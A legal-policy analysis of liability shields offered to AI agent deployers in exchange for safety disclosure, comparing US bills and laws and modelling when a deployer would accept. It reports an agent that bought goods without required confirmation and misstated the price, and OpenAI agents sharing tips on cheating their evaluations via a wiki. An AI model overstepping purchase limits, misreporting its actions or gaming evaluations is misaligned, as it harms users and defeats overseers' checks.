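# Whether Conditional Liability Shields Can Get Deployers of AI Agents to Disclose Safety Information

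## What is a conditional liability shield, and what would agent deployers disclose?

A conditional liability shield is a legal rule that reduces a firm's exposure to lawsuits or penalties if the firm meets certain conditions. Lawmakers and regulators have used such rules in aviation, medicine, securities and environmental law, often to get firms to report problems that outsiders cannot see. Bills introduced in 2025 would extend the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) considered it as a way to deal with harm from AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions. In exchange for less liability when an agent causes harm, a firm that uses agents might identify them to outsiders, keep records of what they do, promise human oversight or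 report accidents.

Suppose a pump maker uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent reads stock levels, compares prices and sends purchase orders. It orders 10,000 custom brass fittings when the factory needs 1,000. The supplier, a small machine shop, makes and ships them. The pump maker refuses the extra 9,000, which fit nobody else's pumps, and the shop loses $100,000. The shop has only the purchase order. The pump maker has the records that would show why the number was wrong: what the agent read, which tools it called, whether an employee clicked "approve", and whether the same thing had happened the month before.

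### The agent and the parties

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, used four tests. The system must do most of a task with little oversight. It must pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change something outside the conversation, such as a file or a web form. Finally, it must cope with vague instructions across different tasks. A script that reorders fittings whenever stock falls below 500 would fail these tests. American contract law uses a much broader category, "electronic agent", which would include the script.

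The developer is the firm that builds the model or the agent. The deployer, which is the pump maker in the example, uses the agent in its business or offers it to customers. The user, such as a purchasing clerk, gives the agent its instructions. The machine shop is an injured third party that had no say in the agent's setup. A firm can hold several of these roles or share one with other firms. Staufer and colleagues describe the agents that businesses build on HubSpot, a marketing and sales platform, as a joint product in which the platform cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model. The pump maker may therefore be unable to disclose some facts about the wrong order.

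### What a deployer risks today

Under negligence, a firm pays if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Under strict liability, a firm pays if its activity or product caused the harm, however careful it was. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Haykel notes that US courts have typically treated standalone software as a service, not a product, so claims over harm from software rest mostly on negligence.

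The machine shop would probably start with contract law, though. According to *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an agent can probably bind the party it acts for. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* allows a contract between two electronic agents "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The act lets individuals, but not companies like the pump manufacturer, escape a transaction if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. The manufacturer's better argument is that a tenfold order should have looked odd to the shop. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) leaves it to emerging industry norms to determine how obvious a mistake must be before the other side should have caught it.

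Negligence is the harder route for the shop because many US courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss between businesses that have a contract. For someone with no contract, such as a pedestrian hit by a van that an agent dispatched, it may be the only route. Haykel notes that the plaintiff must show causation through a chain of developers, deployers and users, that the harm often must have been foreseeable, and that courts have no settled standard for reasonable care with an agent. A plaintiff's own share of the fault can also reduce or end a claim. If a court heard the shop's negligence claim and put half the blame on the shop for not querying the order, the shop would recover $50,000 in 35 states and nothing in ten others. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, even one percent of the blame would end the claim.

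In California, a deployer cannot defend itself by claiming that its AI agent caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in effect since January 2026 according to the trade publication PYMNTS, bars that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, though they can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The Federal Trade Commission takes a similar position on consumer protection, holding companies responsible for what their AI agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* in October 2026.

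Air Canada made an argument close to the forbidden one in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called that "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The decision does not bind US courts, but it is a fair guide to how a judge would react to the argument. A German court reached a similar result in June 2026 in a case over Google's AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

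Moffatt won with a screenshot as evidence, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The airline also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that this evidence would not have helped it. Courts can already hold missing evidence against a company, but only after somebody sues.

In the second incident, even the user could not find out what had gone wrong. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes how Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and it bought a dozen for $31.43. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, but it did not ask, and it then reported the wrong total, $19.68. Fowler could reconstruct only some of what had happened, and OpenAI replied that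 it was still examining why confirmations sometimes failed. Fowler could at least see the agent's interface, but the machine shop would not be able to, and might not even know that software had placed the order. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, identifies this as a barrier to claims, since people harmed by AI often lack proof of its role or do not recognize it.

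### The forms a shield can take

"Shield" covers rules that do very different things to the machine shop. The table assumes that each one applies to its claim.

| Form | What the pump maker gets | Whom it binds | What the shop can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | No liability for the covered claims | Courts and all claimants within the law's scope | Sue another firm, or bring a claim the law does not cover |
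| Liability cap | An upper limit on damages, say $25,000 | Courts and all claimants within the law's scope | Sue and win, but collect at most $25,000 |
| Affirmative defense | The claim fails if the pump maker proves certain facts, such as compliance with a standard | Courts; the burden of proof is on the pump maker | Sue and attack the proof |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes reasonable care until the shop disproves it | Courts; the burden of proof is on the shop | Sue, if it can find evidence of carelessness |
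| Leniency | A regulator waives or reduces penalties for violations the firm reports itself | Only the regulator that made the promise | Sue exactly as before |
| Evidentiary privilege | Certain records or reports stay out of court | Courts and the parties before them | Sue, and prove the case with other evidence |

A "safe harbor" is a shield that protects conduct meeting listed conditions from a given kind of liability. It can work as an immunity or as an affirmative defense. The RISE Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would give immunity to developers who publish documentation about AI tools that licensed professionals use.

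An affirmative defense and a rebuttable presumption have opposite effects on disclosure, though they look similar on paper. To use the defense, the pump maker has to produce its records and show that it met the standard. If it has the presumption instead, it can wait while the shop tries to prove carelessness from records the shop does not hold. (Presumptions can also run against firms. Haykel suggests one under which a court would presume a developer liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice.) With a privilege, a firm may write a franker report because no plaintiff can use it, but that report may be the best evidence the shop could have had. How much evidence the shop loses depends largely on whether the privilege covers only the report or also the logs behind it.

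A shield's scope matters as much as its form. According to Haykel, California's SB 813, another 2025 bill, would create an affirmative defense in suits over personal injury or property damage. The shop has suffered neither, so even a certified firm could not use the defense against the shop's claim.

### What the deployer would disclose, and to whom

Safety-relevant disclosure means sharing information that helps others prevent, trace or learn from harm by an agent. Four kinds come up repeatedly. An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an AI agent and who is responsible for it. If the fittings purchase order had included one, the shop might have phoned before cutting any metal. An oversight commitment is a promise that people will review, approve or be able to stop the agent's actions, for instance that an employee will sign off on every order above $20,000. That would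 have caught the fittings order if the firm had kept the promise, but a confirmation step can fail in use, as the Operator purchase showed. An activity log records the agent's inputs, actions, tool use and human approvals, which helps people work out afterwards what went wrong. An incident report shares the findings with people who were not involved, such as other manufacturers whose agents may misread the same quantity field.

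A deployer's willingness to disclose also depends on whether the information goes to the public, a regulator, a counterparty such as the shop, or an auditor. A full activity log would reveal what the pump maker pays each of its suppliers. The pump maker could show the log to an auditor under a duty of confidence, but would strongly resist disclosing it to the public or the shop.

A company can disclose an incident to one recipient without others learning of it. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in the company's evaluations. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The European Commission then acknowledged that it had received an incident report from the company but would not say when. No US law required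 OpenAI to report the incident.

### How much firms disclose without a shield

The best count available is the Agent Index of Staufer and colleagues, which recorded what the makers of 30 agents had made public by 31 December 2025. Of 240 entries on safety, eight for each agent, 135 were empty. The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Gaps were most common among enterprise agents, the type a pump maker would be likely to use, with 66 percent of their safety entries empty. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about capabilities and little about safety, but it selected its agents differently, so the two sets of counts do not show a trend.

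Twenty-one of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only seven had stable, published technical markers that let websites recognize them, and six appeared to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. One, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically. Enterprise platforms generally left it to the customer, who is the deployer, to tell people they were dealing with an AI.

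Records and controls looked somewhat better. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions, and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them. But a trace on the user's screen doesn't help a supplier. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public material whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

A blank entry in the index means that the researchers found nothing public, but the company may well have tested its agent without publishing the results. The index also covers only the firms that make agents. It doesn't cover the approval rules and logs of the thousands of businesses that use them, which are the records at issue in the fittings case.

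Firms will keep some of those records whatever the law does. FPF points out that action logs can help a company show that a user authorized a purchase. *Building Responsible AI Agents*, which Melcher, Culp and Harned wrote for the law firm Fenwick, advises developers to build in audit logs and to have agents identify themselves, partly because online platforms may otherwise block them. Lawmakers get very little in return if they offer a firm a shield for logs it already keeps.

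### The question

Whether any such shield is justified therefore depends on whether it produces information that would not otherwise exist or that the firm would not otherwise share, and whether that information is worth the liability given up to get it.

For the first part, we should compare what the shield reveals with what would have come out without it. If the pump maker keeps good logs and the shop sues, the shop can demand those logs in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The shield adds information if the pump maker would otherwise have kept no logs or deleted them after a month, if the shop could never have afforded to sue, or if a report reaches other buyers who use the same agent.

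How much a shield costs the shop depends on its form. Suppose the shop had a three-in-ten chance of recovering its full $100,000. Immunity would then cost it $30,000 on average, a $25,000 cap on liability would cost it $22,500, and a regulator's leniency would cost it nothing. Whether the shield is worth the cost depends on how many other wrong orders the information would prevent, and on whether the pump maker would watch its agent less closely once someone else bears the loss.

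## Which trades of liability for disclosure have been proposed or enacted for AI?

Between 2024 and 2026, US lawmakers and one policy writer put forward at least ten rules that would protect AI firms from some form of liability if they disclosed or documented something. The protections vary widely. An Illinois bill would have blocked claims over disasters that kill a hundred people, while a Utah law spares a business with a chatbot a fine of up to $2,500. The rules that would stop injured people from suing mostly protect developers, while those that protect deployers, such as the pump maker, mostly shield them from a regulator's penalties.

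### The RISE Act

The federal RISE Act describes what a firm must disclose in more detail than the other proposals do. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it on June 12, 2025. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a licensed doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client.

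Suppose a structural engineer uses an AI tool to check the loads on a balcony, the tool gets them wrong, and the client has to spend $400,000 on repairs. Today the client could sue the engineer and try to sue the developer. Under the bill, if the developer had met the conditions, the client could sue only the engineer.

The bill defines an error broadly, to include any output, action, recommendation or omission that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", as well as a product's failure to do what the developer says it can do. The immunity therefore covers ordinary carelessness by the developer, but not recklessness or willful misconduct.

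To qualify, the developer must publish two documents before deployment and keep them current. The first is a model card, which describes the sources of the training data, how the developer tested the product, how well it performed, what it is for, where it fails and what the developer has done about the risks. The card must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, so a card with little detail may be enough if the peers' cards also have little detail.

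The other document, the model specification, is more demanding. It contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including the system prompt (the hidden text a model receives before the user types anything), any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers. An agent's specification could show whether the developer told it to ask before spending money. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, its failure modes, and the work it suits.

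The developer may redact text only from the specification, and only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety. It must publish a written justification for each redaction. These rules are strict, but no agency checks the redactions or anything else in the documents. A court would review them only after a client had sued and the developer had claimed immunity.

The developer has 30 days to update the documents after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity only if the missing update caused the harm. Suppose the developer of the balcony tool learns on March 1 that the tool misreads metric units, and publishes nothing. If a balcony fails on March 20, the developer is still immune. If it fails on April 10, someone would have to show that the missing update caused the harm, which would be hard if the engineer never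 read the documents. The 30 days for a failure mode also start only when the developer discovers it, so a developer that tests less has less to report.

The bill overrides state law wherever the immunity applies. It leaves alone state claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

Lummis describes the bill as protecting professionals and their clients. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), she says it creates no blanket immunity and that licensed professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make". The engineer would get better documents, but the developer would no longer be a co-defendant. Since the immunity covers civil liability for the error in general, the engineer probably couldn't recover part of the $400,000 from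 the developer either.

The bill wouldn't help the pump maker, because a purchasing clerk has no professional license and the fittings order therefore isn't covered. Its definition of "developer" includes a company that sells somebody else's AI product under its own brand, so a few deployers could qualify that way. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

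### Certification

The RISE Act leaves developers to judge their own disclosures. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball instead proposed that private bodies, licensed by the government, set safety standards and check that developers meet them. Developers of the most advanced models could choose to join one of these bodies, and in return would be protected from tort suits, meaning civil claims for injury or loss, when somebody else misuses their models. The protection would apply if a thief tricked an agent into paying a false invoice, but it would not cover the developer of the agent that ordered 10,000 fittings, because nobody misused that agent.

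California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, had a similar structure and at first offered much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the state's attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Each organization would have needed a plan to get developers to disclose the risks they had detected, their incident reports and their efforts to reduce the risks. Most of that information would have gone no further than the certifier, which had to give the state only an annual report with aggregated data.

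Certification was then a defense to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Anyone sued could use the defense, including deployers and end users. The committee gave the example of a company that buys a certified driving system for its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The rule was meant to bring out safety information, but the committee saw that it would also give deployers a reason not to examine a certified product, since evidence that they knew of a danger might help prove intent.

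There were doubts about the certifiers too. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, expected only a handful of bodies to qualify and counted itself among them. Applicants would audit their own independence from the industry. The committee feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards, while the attorney general had few ways to oversee them. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought ordinary agencies could not keep up with the technology and independent experts could. The committee agreed that outside evaluation was a good aim but suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive to get certified.

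McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that developers, and only developers, had taken due care. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill as having this form by May 1, 2025, although Haykel's report that August still called the protection an affirmative defense. Within a few weeks, the protection a certificate gave in court fell from nearly complete to very little. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and a plaintiff in a negligence case has to bring evidence of carelessness anyway.

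By January 2026, the bill summary in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer included even the presumption. TechNet, a trade group that had opposed the bill from the start, now complained that it lacked "clear incentives". Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much reduced version on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state until January 1, 2028, to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations", which firms do not have to hire. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognized standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence.

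The signed law also requires less information. Verification organizations must report every year on their methods, governance and funding, but they need not report what they found at the firms they audited. To address the fear of lax certifiers, the law lets a firm pay its auditor at market rates but bars payment that depends on the result. The software industry group BSA still opposed the bill in August 2026, calling it premature and its safeguards on auditors' competence inadequate.

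Fathom has promoted the idea in other states. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that he expected several bills in 2026. Two bills on verification organizations had very different results:

- Ohio's HB 628 keeps a liability shield. According to the Ohio Legislature, the attorney general would license verification organizations, and courts would presume that there was no liability for personal injury or property damage from an AI system that one of them had verified. BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, describes the protection as covering deployers as well as developers. The bill went to the House technology committee on February 4, 2026.
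- Virginia has only ordered a study. Fathom (2026) announced in April that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed a law directing a state commission to evaluate the framework.

Ohio's presumption could protect firms more than the one California dropped. It covers liability itself, not just a finding of carelessness, so it might also help a firm facing a strict liability claim. The amount of added protection depends on what a plaintiff must show to rebut the presumption.

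Verification organizations have also started to appear in proposals that offer firms nothing for using them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would make large frontier developers hire a licensed organization twice a year. It is unclear whether enough competent auditors exist. In a letter opposing a related California bill, four technology and business groups called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but Haykel has similar doubts about the state of the science.

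### Illinois's SB 3444

An Illinois bill offered the largest liability shield in exchange for the least disclosure. State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It defined a frontier developer as one that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

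In return, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and, when it released the model, a summary of its test results. It also had to have followed the protocol before the release. The shield did not depend on following the protocol afterwards, although the protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor deployed models. Developers could redact whatever they thought necessary to protect security, trade secrets or "proprietary information", without the written justification that the RISE Act requires. No official would have reviewed the documents.

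Illinois probably would not have learned anything new from SB 3444. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the Illinois bill treated a developer as compliant if it followed another state's "substantially similar" rules. A developer could therefore have argued that the documents it already had to publish in California entitled it to the Illinois shield.

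The bill's definition of critical harm covers some harm caused by AI agents. Besides harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it includes cases where a model acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Outside the weapons cases, the bill would have protected a developer only when an agent caused a disaster without meaningful human involvement, so it did not reward oversight.

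OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026 (Tolomia 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Two legal scholars also criticized the bill in interviews (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent and recklessness are not the usual tests for liability when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected to giving "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement.

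OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer later told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the safe harbor, according to a report from the newsletter Transformer reprinted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety, and had said nothing about liability. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, the day its deadline expired, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires audits, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports.

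### Rules that reach deployers

Utah has the only rule of this kind that depends on something like an agent identifier. Under its SB 226 of 2025, a business that uses generative AI with consumers must say so when a consumer clearly asks, and in high-risk situations licensed professionals must disclose it without being asked. A business is safe from enforcement of those duties if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of a conversation and throughout it. Utah thus gets disclosure before anyone asks and gives up almost nothing, because the shield covers only the disclosure duties. It does not protect the business if the chatbot's advice injures a customer, and Utah law does not let the business blame the AI for a breach of consumer protection rules.

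Utah's HB 452, also from 2025, comes closer to trading liability protection for disclosure. It gives suppliers of mental-health chatbots an affirmative defense to actions under the state's licensing law for mental-health professions. To qualify, a supplier must write a policy that explains the chatbot's purpose and limits, how licensed therapists take part in its development, how the supplier tests it, and what happens if a user seems to be in danger. The supplier must also keep records on the underlying model, the training data and its privacy practices. It must file the policy with the state's Division of Consumer Protection, so the regulator knows in advance what the supplier has promised. The defense applies only if the supplier was following that policy at the time of the alleged violation.

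The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, gives a defense to developers and deployers that discover their own violations in certain ways. These include feedback, adversarial testing, and an internal review by a firm that substantially complies with the risk management framework of NIST, the federal standards agency, or a comparable framework. Lawyers often describe the act as a safe harbor for firms that follow the NIST framework, but the defense covers only violations that a firm discovers itself. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and most of its prohibitions require intent, for example to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, so careless deployers face little risk of liability under it. Texas does not require firms to publish anything to use the defense, but a firm that wants to end a case by fixing the problem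 within 60 days must send the attorney general a written account of what it did.

Colorado required more of firms in its 2024 AI act. Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, had to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Courts would presume reasonable care if the firm carried out the act's specific duties. A deployer's duties included impact assessments, notices to the people affected, a public summary of the systems it used, and human review of appeals where technically feasible. Deployers also had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering any discrimination. A firm had an affirmative defense if it found and cured a violation while following the NIST framework or a similar one. As in Texas, only the attorney general could sue under the act.

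The legislature postponed the act from February to June 30, 2026. Before then, Governor Jared Polis signed a scaled-back law on May 14, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The 2024 presumption and defense are useful as a design, but they need to be checked against the 2026 act before anyone relies on them as current law.

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025, would let developers and deployers obtain waivers of federal regulations that stand in the way of an AI product. Firms would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explain the risks and how they would limit them, and report harmful incidents within 72 hours. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed. This is one of the stronger proposals for incident reporting, because a firm would have to keep reporting for as long as it wanted the waiver. But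 the waiver applies to rules that federal agencies enforce, so it would not affect the machine shop's claim under state contract law.

### The case for immunity, and its limits

Haykel's report is the only one of these works that deals with the trade specifically for AI agents. Haykel calls immunity the "carrot" and argues that a developer that no longer fears lawsuits has a strong reason to open its safety practices to auditors and the public. Outsiders can then spot problems before an agent hurts anyone, whereas a lawsuit comes only afterwards. The argument depends on liability being the main reason firms stay quiet, because immunity does not address worries about competitors or bad publicity.

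Haykel is skeptical of broad immunity. Participation is voluntary, so reckless or cash-strapped developers may stay out. An audit can go out of date within weeks as models improve, possibly before the certificate expires. The official who supervises the auditors may not know enough to tell when their methods are obsolete. Haykel's example is Operator, which bought eggs without authorization after OpenAI had cleared it for a limited public release. If one of the best-equipped developers could not tell that its own safeguard would fail, an outside auditor's certificate is weak grounds for taking away a victim's claim.

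Haykel does not reject the trade but suggests narrower shields. One would limit immunity to particular uses, as the RISE Act does, and another would cap liability for certified developers. Haykel also considers granting immunity only against claims by parties that chose to use the agent, so that bystanders could still sue.

The last of these works for developers but is hard to transfer to deployers. The pump maker chose the agent and signed a contract with its developer, so it seems fair that the pump maker should bear some of the risk. The machine shop also has a contract, but it agreed to sell fittings to the pump maker, not to deal with an agent, and may not have known there was one. A deployer's shield that blocked claims by "contracting parties" would block the shop's claims, though the shop is the kind of victim Haykel wants to protect. The rule would have to depend on whether the other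 side knew about the agent and accepted it, which would at least give deployers a reason to identify their agents.

Haykel also suggests making immunity conditional on joining a fund that compensates victims without proof of fault. The fund could pay the shop even if the shop could not sue. But nobody yet has enough data on agent failures to calculate what firms should contribute, and Haykel proposes starting with pilot programs in narrow areas such as unauthorized financial transactions.

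### The trades compared

| Trade | Who gets protection | From which claims | What the firm discloses, and to whom | Who checks | What forfeits protection | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | Developers | Civil claims over errors when a licensed professional uses the product | Model card and specification to the public; limits and failure modes to professionals | No agency; a court if someone sues | Recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud; a missing update that causes harm | Introduced June 2025 and sent to committee |
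| SB 813, first version (California) | Developers, deployers and users | Personal injury and property damage | Risks, incidents and fixes to a private certifier; aggregated data to the state | Certifiers that the attorney general designates | Losing certification before the injury; intentional misconduct | Signed September 2026 without the shield |
| Ball's framework | Frontier developers | Tort claims over misuse by others | Whatever the private body requires | Private bodies with a government license | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence; breaking the body's rules | A paper, not a bill |
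| HB 628 (Ohio) | Developers and deployers | Personal injury and property damage | Evidence of risk mitigation to a verification organization | Organizations that the attorney general licenses | Evidence that rebuts the presumption | Sent to House committee February 2026 |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Frontier developers | Critical harms | Safety protocol and test summary to the public | No agency; a court if someone sues | Intent or recklessness; failing to publish, or to follow the protocol before release | Returned to Assignments Committee May 2026 |
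| SB 226 (Utah) | Businesses that use generative AI with consumers | State enforcement of the duty to disclose AI | That it is AI, to the user | Division of Consumer Protection | Failing to say so at the start and throughout | Took effect 2025 |
| HB 452 (Utah) | Suppliers of mental-health chatbots | Actions under mental-health licensing law | Written safety policy to the state | Division of Consumer Protection; courts | Breaking the filed policy | Took effect 2025 |
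| AI governance act (Texas) | Developers and deployers | Enforcement by the attorney general | Nothing in advance; an account of any cure to the attorney general | Attorney general | Having no testing, review or feedback that uncovered the violation | Took effect January 2026 |
| 2024 AI act (Colorado) | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Enforcement by the attorney general over discrimination | Notices to people affected; a public summary; discrimination reports to the attorney general | Attorney general | Failing the act's duties; leaving a violation uncured | Postponed; scaled-back law signed May 2026 |
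| SANDBOX Act (federal) | Developers and deployers | Enforcement of the waived federal rules | Risks, safeguards and incidents to the federal government | White House science office and the agencies concerned | Breaking the terms of the waiver | Introduced September 2025 |

None of the ten trades is specifically about agents, although most define AI broadly enough to include them. Six cover deployers, or seven counting the first version of SB 813. Of those six, only Ohio's bill would clearly help a deployer defend against a lawsuit by an injured person. The two Utah laws, the Texas act and Colorado's 2024 act protect firms from enforcement by the state, and the SANDBOX Act would protect them from enforcement of federal rules.

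The conditions have little to do with how an agent behaves in use. One trade, Utah's SB 226, requires an identifier, but it doesn't require the chatbot to disclose who is responsible for it. Only Colorado's act made human involvement in individual decisions a condition, and only on appeal. Colorado's act, the SANDBOX Act and the first version of SB 813 require some form of incident report. No trade in the table makes an activity log an express condition, though a verification organization in Ohio could presumably demand one before approving a system.

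The pump maker could therefore accept every one of these offers open to it without changing what it owes the machine shop or helping the shop see the agent's log.

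## When is it worth a deployer's while to accept the trade?

Suppose a legislature offered the pump maker a shield that did cover its suppliers' claims. The company would keep a full activity log and hand it over whenever its agent caused a loss. In return, courts would award the injured party only part of that loss. Whether the company should accept depends on how much liability the shield removes and how much the log would help the other side in court.

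### The participation condition

Let h be the chance that the agent causes a serious loss in a given year, and D the damages for that loss. Without a log, the supplier may never learn that an agent placed the order, or may sue and fail for lack of proof. Let q0 be the chance that the company has to pay anyway. If the company turns the shield down, it pays an average of hq0D a year, which is its baseline liability.

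A log raises the chance of paying to q1. Courts already admit a company's internal safety reports as evidence of what it knew or could have foreseen, and the legal paper *Operational Agency* (2026) treats AI logs as the modern equivalent. The shield takes away a share s of the liability, so the company pays h(1 − s)q1D on average. It also bears c, the cost of disclosure, which includes the work of keeping the log, any damage to its reputation and the loss of business secrets. The company gains by joining when its baseline liability is higher than these two costs together, which comes to:

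hD[q0 − (1 − s)q1] > c

The wrong fittings order cost the machine shop $100,000, but the same agent could do more damage. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance each year of placing an order that costs a supplier $5 million, perhaps because a foundry builds tooling for a part nobody needs. Let q0 be 0.2, q1 be 0.6 and c be $10,000. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the company takes the same care whether or not it joins, so h is 2 percent either way.

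Without a log, the pump maker pays an average of $20,000 a year in liability. With a log and no shield, it would pay $60,000, plus $10,000 for disclosure. It comes out ahead only if the shield cuts the $60,000 to less than $10,000, a reduction of more than 83 percent. For a $5 million loss, that means a cap below about $833,000. The first 67 percent of the reduction only brings liability back to $20,000, offsetting the increase caused by the log's better evidence. The rest covers the cost of disclosure.

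If q0 were 0.5, the baseline liability would be $50,000 and a shield of just over 33 percent would be enough. A smaller shield would work because the deployer would face more liability if it refused the trade. A legal presumption against companies that cannot produce a log would raise the baseline liability in this way.

With q0 at 0.2, even full immunity saves the pump maker only $20,000 a year, so no shield can make disclosure worthwhile once its cost, c, reaches $20,000.

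The condition also implies that the people harmed by a company's agent in effect pay for the log. A company joins only if its liability falls by more than c, so the people its agent harms must lose more than c in compensation. With an 83 percent reduction in damages, a supplier with a $5 million loss would collect about $833,000 six times in ten, instead of the full $5 million twice in ten. Its average recovery would fall from $1 million to $500,000.

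A regulator's leniency doesn't shield the pump maker from the supplier's claim, so s stays at zero for that claim. If a leniency program required the pump maker to give its logs to suppliers, private lawsuits and disclosure costs would leave the company $50,000 a year worse off. It would accept only if the program saved it more than that in fines.

### How large a discount makes a violator confess?

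*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models when people who have broken a rule will report themselves. In the model, an authority examines some of the population at random and fines the violators it finds. Suppose it examines one firm in ten and the fine is $1 million. A violator that keeps quiet will pay $100,000 on average. If the authority charges $100,000 to every violator that confesses, violators have no reason to keep quiet.

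The 90 percent discount does not weaken deterrence, because a firm deciding whether to break the rule faces the same expected cost as before. The authority saves money because it no longer has to examine the firms that confess. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they exchange a small chance of a ruinous fine for a smaller fine that is certain.

This is a special case of the participation condition. A confession makes liability certain, so q1 is 1, and the model leaves out other costs of confessing, so c is 0. The violator reports if the discount is at least 1 − q0. If q0, the chance of getting caught, is 0.2, the discount has to be at least 80 percent.

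The right discount depends on what the authority already knows. Kaplow and Shavell would give a large discount to someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small one to someone who confesses after the police have built a case. A deployer that reports an error nobody else has noticed should therefore get better terms than one that reports after receiving a letter from the supplier's lawyer.

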